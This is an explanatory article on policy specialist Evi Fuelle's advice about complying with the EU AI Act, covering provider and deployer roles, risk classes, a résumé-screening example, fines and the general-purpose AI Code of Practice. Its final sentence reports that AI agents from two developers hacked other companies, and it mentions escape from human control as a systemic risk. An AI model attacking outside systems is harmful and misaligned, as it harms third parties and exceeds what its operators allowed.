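# Evi Fuelle on the EU AI Act and how companies should comply with it

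## Who is Evi Fuelle, and what does the EU AI Act ask of companies?

Evi Fuelle is an AI policy specialist who has worked for a technology trade association, the European Union's mission in Washington and two AI companies. Between 2023 and 2025, as global policy director of Credo AI, she wrote and spoke about the EU AI Act and how companies should prepare for it. Credo AI sells software for AI governance, meaning the policies, roles, records and checks that an organisation keeps for the AI it builds, buys or uses. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, starting with most of its bans in February 2025 and ending with the rules for AI inside regulated products in August 2028.

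### Career

Fuelle studied international affairs and then EU policy at James Madison University in Virginia, and began her career in transatlantic trade at the Trans-Atlantic Business Council and the US Department of Commerce. From 2015 to 2019 she worked on cybersecurity and privacy at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of large technology companies. According to the Atlantic Council's *Evi Fuelle* page, she also launched the association's first AI working group. From 2019 to 2022 she advised on digital economy policy at the EU Delegation to the United States, where she supported the European Commission's digital department on several pieces of legislation, including the AI Act. She was there when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and during the early reactions to it. None of her published biographies credits her with writing any of the Act's text.

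Fuelle led the policy team at Credo AI. She is now global AI policy lead at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, and a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She also belongs to an expert group on AI risk and accountability at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose *Evi Fuelle* page lists her as a business stakeholder. That label also fits her writing on the Act, because all of her known signed work on it dates from her years as a policy director at Credo AI, a vendor, though she had also seen the law from the EU's side.

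### Her public record on the Act

Fuelle's signed work consists of three articles on Credo AI's website. *How Businesses can Prepare for the EU AI Act* came out under her name alone on 14 April 2023. *What is the EU AI Act?*, a set of frequently asked questions, followed on 18 May 2023, with Ehrik Aldana as contributor. *The EU AI Act*, which she wrote with her colleague Lucía Gamboa, appeared on 1 August 2024, the day the law entered into force.

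Both 2023 articles describe a draft of the AI Act, which matters when judging what Fuelle said in them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement only in December 2023, and the Council formally approved the law on 21 May 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page. The 2024 article, by far the shortest of the three, is the only one about the law as adopted.

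In July 2024 she also gave an interview to the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit with corporate members. In the interview, *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), she said that she took findings from researchers and Credo AI's customers to policymakers, to show them "what works and what doesn't", and that her team told companies which risks policymakers were worried about. She discussed AI governance in general and did not mention the AI Act by name.

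Then there are the talks. Most took place at conferences of the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. The IAPP's *Evi Fuelle* page and a second one under the same title, also the IAPP's *Evi Fuelle*, give the names of the sessions and her role, but nothing of what she said:

- "A Global Perspective on Preparing for the EU AI Act" (speaker, UK, 2024). The subtitle refers to lessons from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.
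- "Lessons Learned: Operationalizing NIST's AI RMF and Other Governance Frameworks" (speaker, Washington, April 2024). The AI RMF is a voluntary risk management framework from the US standards agency.
- "Advancing AI Literacy" (moderator, 2024).
- "Benchmarking Your AI Governance Program" (speaker, 2025).
- "Creating AI Governance for the Global Enterprise" (speaker, UK, 2025).

Only one of these titles mentions the Act. On 13 December 2023, five days after the political agreement on the Act, Credo AI held a webinar entirely about it with Fuelle, Gamboa and Susannah Shattuck, the company's head of product. But Credo AI's *EU AI Act Update* (2023) is an unsigned announcement with a list of topics, so its wording cannot be attributed to Fuelle.

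Credo AI had a commercial interest in the subject. It was already offering demonstrations of a product called EU AI Act Readiness while the Act was still a draft, and it markets its platform as a way to "fulfill EU AI Act obligations". Each of the three articles ends by offering the company's services and has a disclaimer that it is not legal advice. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but the company stood to gain if readers concluded that they had a lot to do and should start soon, which is a good reason to compare what she told them with the law itself.

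### How the Act works

The AI Act applies the method of EU product-safety law to AI systems. Under that method, a product such as a lift or a toy has to meet certain requirements before it goes on sale, somebody checks that it does, and public authorities monitor the market afterwards. The Act defines AI systems broadly, as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

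A company's duties depend mostly on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on the Act, describes this as the function the system performs together with the specific purpose and manner of its use. The underlying technique matters less. Software that sorts job applications into promising and unpromising carries some of the heaviest duties in the Act, while a spam filter carries almost none, even if the two programs work in much the same way.

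The law applies to public and private bodies, inside or outside the EU, that put an AI system on the EU market or use one there. It therefore covers an American company with European customers. It exempts research and prototyping before a product's release, as well as systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Duties also depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional activity. In the Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Fuelle and Gamboa list four further roles (importer, distributor, product manufacturer and authorised representative), but most of the Act's obligations apply to providers and deployers.

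A company can have different roles for different systems, and its role can change. A deployer that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, in the official text that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

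### From banned uses to spam filters

The European Commission's current overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The police also may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, although member states can make exceptions by law for purposes such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

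The ninth ban, which legislators added in 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It shows how the Act can divide responsibility for a single harm between providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to generate such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to generate such material.

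High-risk systems are legal, but the Act's main duties apply to them. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that must pass an outside check under existing EU safety law. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. After the 2026 amendment, software that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

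The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, and it is the one that matters to most companies outside manufacturing. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

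A system in one of these sectors is high-risk only if it is intended for one of the specific uses that the annex names, such as filtering job applications or evaluating someone's creditworthiness. A spam filter, for example, is not high-risk just because a bank uses it.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, use suitable data to train and test it, and make sure that it logs its activity. The provider must also write documentation from which an authority can judge compliance, and give deployers clear information. The system must allow for human oversight and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A conformity assessment must then show that the system meets these requirements. Depending on the type of system, either the provider or an independent body carries out the assessment, and must repeat it after a substantial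 modification. The provider also needs a quality management system and an entry in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

The bank that uses the CV-screening tool has fewer obligations. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, and assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it. Any input data the bank supplies must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The bank must tell applicants that the tool plays a part in decisions about them, and an applicant can ask for an explanation of a decision that has legal effects. Employers that use high-risk AI on their own staff must inform those staff beforehand. Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that score people's credit, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

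The next level down covers disclosure. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot. Providers of generative AI have to mark its output so that machines can detect it. Deployers have to label deep fakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants may well be subject to both.

Everything else is minimal risk, a category that the Commission says includes the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU. The Act introduces almost no rules for these systems. The Commission's overview says it introduces none, but Article 4 requires providers and deployers of AI systems at every risk level to support their staff's AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, the article has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

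### Models, authorities and fines

A large language model can be used in a spam filter or a hiring tool, so it is hard to classify by intended purpose. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which apply to the model's provider whatever its customers build. According to the European Commission, the provider must document the model, give certain information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation requirements.

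Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or an escape from human control. The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attack. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show compliance. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model is normally responsible for that product, under the rules for AI systems.

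Enforcement is divided in roughly the same way. National authorities supervise AI systems, and the AI Office, a body inside the Commission, supervises GPAI models. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines. The 2026 amendment clarified its powers over systems that a company builds on its own model. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists exceptions that stay with national authorities, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. The AI Office would thus normally supervise a hiring tool from the developer of the underlying model, while a national authority would supervise a rival tool from a company that licenses the same model.

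The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by GPAI providers, it is €15 million or 3%. Small companies face the lower of the two amounts. The maximum fine for giving authorities false or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. The Commission's questions and answers list 1.5% instead, but Fuelle and Gamboa give 1%, as does Article 99 of the Act.

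## How did Fuelle tell companies to prepare?

Fuelle's advice on preparing for the Act comes mainly from two Credo AI articles. Her August 2024 article with Gamboa gives a procedure for companies to follow, and her May 2023 FAQ lists documents they should expect to produce. She has no known press quotations on the subject.

Some of the wording was also the company's. A sentence in the FAQ about the "time and effort" that compliance takes reappeared in a Credo AI press release that October, and the 2024 article shares a sentence with Credo AI's unsigned web page *The EU Act Enterprise Guide*. So the articles are good evidence of the advice Fuelle published under her name, but weaker evidence of how she would phrase it herself.

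### The procedure

Fuelle and Gamboa told companies to spend the next several months on two jobs: identifying and classifying their AI systems, and setting up an AI governance framework for the whole company. Their procedure comes to five steps:

1. Decide whether the tool is an "AI system" as the Act defines the term.
2. Work out the company's role: provider, deployer, distributor, importer, product manufacturer or authorised representative.
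3. Classify each use by risk: unacceptable, high, general-purpose AI, low or transparency, or minimal.
4. Read off the duties that go with that role and that risk class.
5. Build the governance framework.

The first two steps can save a company a lot of work. Traditional software that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, according to *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an October 2024 guide by the law firm Matheson. A company that knows its role can also ignore the duties of the other five roles, unless it has more than one.

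The six roles are the right ones, since the Act groups the same six under the word "operator", as the marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Other guides use much the same order, which is probably a point in favour of Fuelle and Gamboa's procedure. Orrick's *The EU AI Act 6 Steps to Take Before 2 August 2026* (2025) starts with a map of the company's systems and then turns to the company's role, while the questionnaire in Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* begins with the definition and the same six roles.

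Fuelle and Gamboa don't explain who should run the governance framework, their last step, or what it should contain. *EU AI Act High-Risk Systems* (2026), a note for American companies by the law firm Faegre Drinker, gives more detail. The firm says legal, privacy, security, product and procurement teams should share the work, and contracts with suppliers should cover classification, documentation, incident reporting and audit rights. Faegre Drinker had almost two more years of official guidance to draw on.

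### What to have ready

In the FAQ, Fuelle listed what a company might have to provide, depending on the risk level of its system:

- technical documentation, including how the developer built the system, how well it performs, what could go wrong, how people oversee it and what has changed over its lifetime
- a risk assessment to determine the system's level of risk
- a list of the harmonised standards that the company has applied in full
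- a plan for monitoring the system after its sale
- a certificate from an outside body, and a CE marking, the label for products that meet EU rules

Most of these items match the draft Act's annex on technical documentation and belong in the provider's file. A company that only buys AI doesn't have to write all of this itself, although it should know which of these documents its vendor has. Such a company could easily have concluded otherwise, because Fuelle addressed the list to any organisation "using or building AI systems".

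In the risk assessment, a company determines a system's risk class mainly by comparing its intended purpose with the lists in the Act, rather than by measuring how dangerous it is. The company measures and reduces the dangers afterwards, and the provider of a high-risk system has to keep doing so for as long as the system is in use.

Harmonised standards are voluntary technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows them can presume that it meets the requirements they cover. The Commission reports that the two bodies in charge, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline. A provider that has no such standard to apply can leave its list of standards empty, but it must describe how it met the requirements.

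### An example: buying a résumé-screening tool

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion buys a résumé-screening tool and uses it to hire in Germany. The tool, trained on past applications, scores and ranks new ones.

It is an AI system because it infers its scores from the résumés it receives. A filter that only discarded résumés without a certain keyword probably would not be one.

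The vendor is the provider and the hiring company is the deployer. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Faegre Drinker notes in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* that an American company that assesses candidates based in the EU may be subject to the rules. A vendor from outside the EU would also need an authorised representative inside it, and a local firm that resold the tool would be a distributor, so a single product can involve several of the six roles.

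The next step is to determine the system's risk class. Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* quotes Annex III as covering systems used "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". One of the examples in the European Commission's *Employment* is an automated job matching and ranking tool, which is high-risk.

Fuelle and Gamboa left out an exception. Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a system out of the high-risk class if, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment without much effect on its outcome. The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. According to Faegre Drinker, they would exempt software that schedules interviews or organises the information in résumés. But the exception never applies to profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone,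 so it doesn't cover a tool that scores applicants. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change the classification, so such a tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

This table lists the duties that the vendor and the hiring company now have. The list of the vendor's duties comes from activeMind.legal's *Article 16* and an overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing, and the list of the hiring company's duties comes from the European Commission's *Article 26*.

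| | Vendor (provider) | Hiring company (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify, document and reduce risks continuously | Follow the instructions and monitor the tool |
| Data | Train and test on relevant, representative data | Supply relevant, representative input data, where it controls the input |
| Oversight | Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Give the job to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
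| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Paperwork | Technical documentation, quality management system, conformity assessment, declaration of conformity, CE marking, registration | Use the vendor's information in any data protection impact assessment it has to make |
| Informing people | Give the hiring company clear instructions | Tell applicants about the tool, and tell staff and their representatives if it will also assess staff |
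| Problems | Correct the tool and report serious incidents | Tell the vendor and the authority about a risk and suspend use; report serious incidents immediately |

The 2026 amendment postponed these duties for hiring tools until 2 December 2027. The hiring company will not need a fundamental rights impact assessment for this tool, because that duty applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

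The vendor can carry out the conformity assessment itself. Under the 2024 text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 43*, hiring tools go through "internal control", which involves no outside body. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation.

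The right-hand column is shorter, but the hiring company can't hand it over to the vendor. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who helps deployers prepare calls "That is the vendor's job" a common misconception. The company's governance framework would need at least an inventory entry for the tool, a named person to oversee it, somewhere to keep the logs, and a notice for applicants.

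#### How the buyer could become a provider

The hiring company can also take on every duty in the vendor's column. The current text in European Commission's *Article 25* has three ways for this to happen, which would look something like this:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on the tool. A contract can still leave the duties with the vendor.
- It modifies the tool substantially. It might retrain the tool on its own hiring records, in a way that the vendor's conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance.
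- It takes a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, and changes its purpose to ranking applicants.

The chatbot case is probably the easiest to get into by accident, because employees can use a chatbot to review résumés without the legal department knowing. The retraining case is harder to judge. In June 2026, the AI Office was still developing its guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE.

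Once the hiring company becomes the provider, the vendor stops being the provider of that system but normally has to help with compliance, which includes disclosing the tool's known limitations and failure modes. Fuelle and Gamboa list the six roles without mentioning that a company can move from one to another. For a company that buys most of its AI, this is the most serious gap in their article.

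#### The maximum fine

A breach of these high-risk duties carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, which for this company means €60 million. *Article 99* applies this maximum to providers and deployers alike, based on each company's own turnover, so the buyer may face a larger fine than the vendor. A vendor with 100 employees and a turnover of €40 million would face at most €1.2 million, because small companies face the lower of the two amounts.

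Fuelle and Gamboa gave only the highest and lowest of the Act's three maximum fines, 7% and 1% of turnover. A reader applying those to this company's €2 billion turnover would have calculated €140 million or €20 million, neither of which is the maximum for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

### How accurate was the advice?

Two statements in the FAQ were wrong even for the draft that Fuelle was describing. She wrote that whether a company is "in scope" depends largely on whether its AI system is high-risk, but scope depends on the company's role and its connection to the EU. The company behind a customer service chatbot is also in scope, with lighter duties. Fuelle may have meant that the Act would affect companies with high-risk systems most, since the passage begins with the Act's impact outside Europe. But few readers could have worked that out, because her list of "high-risk" sectors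 and uses wrongly includes everything from social scoring down to spam filters.

She also wrote that limited-risk systems may need a conformity assessment, but only high-risk systems do. The penalty table in the same FAQ is correct on this point, since the only requirement it lists for limited-risk systems is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system.

The certificate is a less clear-cut case. Fuelle wrote that a company's responsibilities "could include" one, and outside bodies do assess some high-risk products. They also assess biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. But in the other seven areas of Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, a rule that was already in the 2021 draft. The FAQ doesn't mention self-assessment, so a company that relied on it might have asked the vendor of a résumé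 tool for a certificate that the vendor doesn't need. The company should instead ask for the EU declaration of conformity, which the vendor draws up itself.

Other differences arise only because the FAQ predates the adopted Act. Fuelle said the ban on social scoring applied to public authorities, as it did in the Commission's draft, but the adopted ban also covers private companies. She also used the draft's fine amounts and its term for deployers, "users". None of this was a mistake in May 2023, but the FAQ is no longer a reliable guide to the law.

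The 2024 article is closer to the law, and its problems are mostly simplifications. It lists general-purpose AI as a risk class, but the Act has separate rules for it alongside the four risk levels. A résumé tool that a vendor builds on a large language model is still high-risk, so a company that classified it only as "General Purpose AI" would miss nearly everything in the table above.

Fuelle and Gamboa also name only four main duties for high-risk systems: risk management, human oversight, transparency reporting, and monitoring before and after sale. They wrote that the duties "include" these four, so the list isn't wrong, but it leaves out data quality, technical documentation, logging, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Fuelle had named all of these more than a year earlier in her FAQ about the draft law, so the FAQ would give a provider of high-risk AI a better checklist than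 the later article about the finished law.

### AI literacy and banned uses

Neither article covers AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to use AI responsibly. Credo AI published advice on it in early 2025, shortly before the literacy duty and the first bans began to apply on 2 February. That article's author is unknown, so its advice can only be attributed to the company.

Credo AI recommended different training for different jobs. A healthcare professional who uses AI for diagnosis needs to know different things from a bank employee who uses it to detect fraud. Credo AI also described a questionnaire in its software for establishing whether a use is banned, what role the company has and whether the use is high-risk. This is close to Fuelle and Gamboa's procedure, except that the check for bans comes first. That seems the better order, because a company has to stop a banned use whatever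 role it has.

Companies originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Legislators softened that duty in 2026, and a recital in Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones, as the reason. Tailoring training to each job still fits the new wording, under which companies must take account of their staff's technical knowledge and experience. The change will do little to help the company with the résumé tool, because Article 26 separately requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training.

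Credo AI's summary of the banned uses was broadly accurate, though it called live facial recognition by the police "strictly forbidden" and left out the exceptions. An employer checking its software for banned uses would look mainly for emotion recognition, which the Act bans in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. A company that made this check in early 2025 needs to repeat it for any system that can generate images or video, because of new rules on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. These rules apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

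## What did Fuelle say about general-purpose AI and the Code of Practice?

Fuelle's most detailed text on general-purpose AI is her article of 14 April 2023. ChatGPT had come out less than five months earlier, and EU legislators were still debating how the law should treat the models behind such products. She correctly expected the law to require testing and documentation, but she was partly wrong about which companies would have to do this. The final Code of Practice came out more than two years after her article, and no signed statement by her about it has turned up.

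### Where the institutions stood in April 2023

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the Council and the Parliament then negotiate the final text. Fuelle went through their positions in that order.

The Commission's proposal dates from April 2021, before most people had used a large language model. Fuelle wrote that it "largely exempted" general-purpose AI because developers could avoid certain documentation and accountability duties if their system had no predetermined high-risk use. The system would become high-risk only if a developer significantly modified or adapted it for such a use. She attributed this to an exemption clause in Article 28 of the proposal. She was right about the effect, but the proposal had no separate rules on general-purpose AI. Its main duties depended on a system's purpose, so they didn't cover a model without a particular purpose. If a company had turned a language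 model into a résumé-screening tool, nearly all the duties under that draft would have fallen on that company and very few on the model's developer.

The Council took a different position in December 2022. It wanted certain high-risk requirements to cover general-purpose AI too, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, studied the likely impact and adopted an implementing act, a follow-up measure that fills in the details of a law. Further acts could set out how model developers should cooperate with companies that build high-risk systems on their models, in particular what information they should pass on. Fuelle described this as deferring the question. That seems fair, since developers could not have worked out from the Council's text what they would have to do.

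The Parliament had not yet settled its position. Its members were worried about models that had no predetermined use and could "still be high risk", and Fuelle thought they would probably propose four safeguards. She said the details might only come later, in an annex or an implementing act, and that "we can only speculate" about the final text.

The Parliament went on to propose specific duties for what it called foundation models, but the final rules came out of negotiations between the institutions later that year. Comparing Fuelle's four safeguards with the final law is therefore a better test of how useful the article was to a company that began preparing in 2023 than of how accurate her forecast was.

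### The four safeguards and the adopted law

Article 53 of the Act lists the duties of all GPAI model providers, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The table compares Fuelle's expectations with the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* and the copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

| What Fuelle expected | All GPAI models (Article 53) | Only models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
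|---|---|---|
| Developers test for reasonably foreseeable risks and expected outcomes | Providers document how they tested the model and what they found | Providers evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Developers test for specific safety, performance and quality standards | No equivalent | Providers use standardised, state-of-the-art methods to evaluate the model |
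| "Downstream providers" write extensive documentation, similar to model cards | The model's own provider writes the documentation | The same, even if the model is open-source |
| Developers and providers keep giving information about significant updates | Providers keep the documentation up to date | Providers also track and report serious incidents |

Fuelle was right about the kind of testing duty but expected it to cover many more companies. Article 53 requires a provider whose model has no systemic risk to describe its tests, but doesn't say which risks it has to test for. Her phrase "reasonably foreseeable" appears in the law's definition of systemic risk, but there it refers to effects on things like public health, security or fundamental rights that can spread at scale. A model that sometimes invents legal citations poses a foreseeable risk to the lawyer who relies on it, but probably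 not a systemic one.

The Act also doesn't set a score that an advanced model must reach, though Article 55 regulates how the provider evaluates it. Fuelle's article could have led a company to wait for the EU to publish safety and performance thresholds for models, but the EU has not published any.

The biggest difference is in the documentation. A model card is a short document that describes what a model can do, how well it performs and where it fails. Fuelle's list assigned the writing of a similar document to "downstream providers", but the takeaways at the top of the same article assigned it to both model providers and downstream developers. She also used both "developer" and "provider" for the companies that train models. A start-up with a writing assistant built on someone else's model could have concluded that it would have to document a model whose inner workings it had never seen.

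Article 53 requires a model's provider to prepare two sets of information. The first covers training, testing and evaluation, and the provider gives it to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask. The second is for companies that want to build on the model, and must explain its capabilities and limitations well enough for them to meet their own duties under the Act. Two annexes list the minimum contents of each set, as Fuelle said might happen.

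Neither set has to be public, although developers often publish their model cards. Fuelle had noticed that legislators wanted more public transparency about intended uses, unexpected outcomes and training data. Of these, Article 53 requires publication only about training data. Every provider must release a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template.

Her expectation about updates proved the most accurate. Providers must keep both sets of information current. This matters a good deal to companies that build on a model, because a new version can change how their own products behave.

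Fuelle's list omits some of the adopted rules. Providers need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders' decisions to reserve their works from text and data mining. The rules also create a separate class of models with systemic risk. Fuelle thought the EU would keep judging the severity of risk by the context in which people use AI. It does this for AI systems, but it gives some models extra duties because of their capabilities.

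### Who needed to prepare?

Fuelle addressed the article to model providers and to companies that build applications on their models, and wrote that both "need to start preparing for the EU AIA". Her examples of model providers were Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and her examples of application companies were Copy.ai, HyperWrite, Jasper, Mem and Writer.

This was reasonable advice for both groups, but it gave them little to act on. She told organisations to build "organizational readiness for AI Governance" without saying what that involved. She could hardly have given a checklist for rules that nobody had written yet, but she could have told the application companies to find out which models they depended on and what the developers would disclose about them. That would have been useful under any of the three institutions' positions.

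The division between her two groups has also changed. Writer, which she named as an application company, is now listed as a signatory in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which only providers of GPAI models can sign. Of the six model providers she named, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on the list, while Baidu, Meta and NVIDIA are not. A company that starts by building on other people's models may therefore need to check its role again once it trains or adapts its own. The Commission has published guidelines to help companies decide whether they count as a model's provider.

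### How the Code came about

Neither the Council nor the Parliament had asked for a code of practice in its position. The idea probably came from an informal paper from November 2023. In it, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct and mandatory model cards instead. The negotiators kept the binding rules and added codes as a way to comply with them.

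The AI Office began the drafting process in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to write the text. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere took part, and the experts received over 1,600 written submissions. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts. Other participants relied mostly on written comments and large plenary meetings, where few of them got to speak.

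The first draft of the Code was published on 14 November 2024 and had 36 pages. The second, on 19 December, had 66 pages and a new structure of commitments, measures and performance indicators. The experts split the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, into separate sections and set out 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk. The final version followed on 10 July, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. On 1 August, the day before the GPAI rules began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessments that the Code was adequate.

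#### Credo AI's part in it

Credo AI calls itself an "active contributor to the GPAI Code of Practice" in an article by Rovilos (2025), in *Building Trust by Design*, about a different code. He doesn't explain what the company contributed. No submission by Credo AI has turned up, nor any record that Fuelle took part, although she was its policy director for at least some of the drafting period. With so many participants, "active contributor" could mean anything from detailed amendments to a few comments on one draft. The company isn't among the signatories, but that isn't evidence of whether it contributed, since it sells governance software and could sign only as the provider of a GPAI model.

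Rovilos is more specific about the later code, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated content. Credo AI joined its working groups in November 2025, and he wrote that the company wanted to turn the transparency duties into controls that companies can test, with evidence that auditors and regulators can use. Credo AI also planned to argue for compatible technical formats, privacy protections and tools that small companies can afford. These aims fit the company's business, but they don't show what Fuelle thought about either code.

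### What the Code contains and what a signature does

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, in which a provider can record the information that Article 53 requires. The form is probably the closest thing in the EU's rules to the model cards that Fuelle had in mind. The Copyright chapter helps providers set up the copyright policy they need. These two chapters are for all GPAI providers, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The template for the public summary of training content is not part of the Code, and providers have to use it whether or not they sign the Code.

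Signing the Code of Practice creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, according to the Commission. The AI Office will concentrate on whether a signatory keeps to its commitments. A provider that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other adequate means, and can expect more questions. The AI Office may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

But signing the Code does not prove compliance. The Act gives harmonised standards a stronger status, and the Code is meant to serve until such a standard exists for GPAI models.

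Providers can also sign only part of the Code. The Commission lists 21 signatories and, separately, xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

### What do companies further down the chain gain?

If the vendor of the résumé-screening tool from the earlier example builds it on another company's language model, it can't sign the Code as a mere customer, and the model provider's signature doesn't make the tool compliant. The vendor mainly gains information about the model's capabilities and limitations, which it needs to manage the tool's risks and write its own technical documentation. Article 53 gives it a right to that information even if the model provider never signs, but a provider that uses the standard form will probably deliver information that is clearer and easier to compare.

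The provider of an open-source model doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation if the licence is genuinely open, the weights and basic information about architecture and usage are public, and the model doesn't carry systemic risk. A vendor that chooses such a model to save money may therefore have to do more of the testing itself.

If a model provider withholds information, the vendor can complain to the Commission, though some start-ups will not want to complain about their most important supplier. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the vendor to identify itself, explain why it qualifies to complain, and give reasons and enough information to assess the alleged breach.

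The company that uses the finished tool to hire people gains less. Article 53 gives it no right to the model's documentation, and the complaints channel is only for companies that build AI systems. The hiring company depends on the vendor's instructions, but it can still ask the vendor, ideally before buying, which model the tool runs on and which chapters of the Code the model's provider has signed.

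### Enforcement since August 2026

GPAI providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office had no power to enforce the rules. It promised not to reproach signatories acting in good faith who had not yet carried out every commitment. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

That first year ended on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office can now enforce the rules for GPAI models. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and the national authorities. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office's first choice with the providers of the most advanced models is still a "technical compliance dialogue", a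 continuing exchange about how they assess and reduce risks. The Office doesn't intend to begin with fines, but if dialogue isn't enough, it can use its formal powers, which go as far as having a model withdrawn or recalled.

The AI Office used some of those powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 providers. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

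Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, so he saw the process from their side. He concluded that the AI Office expects providers to have their documentation ready by now, and to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code is becoming the standard even for companies that chose not to sign it.

In October 2026, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

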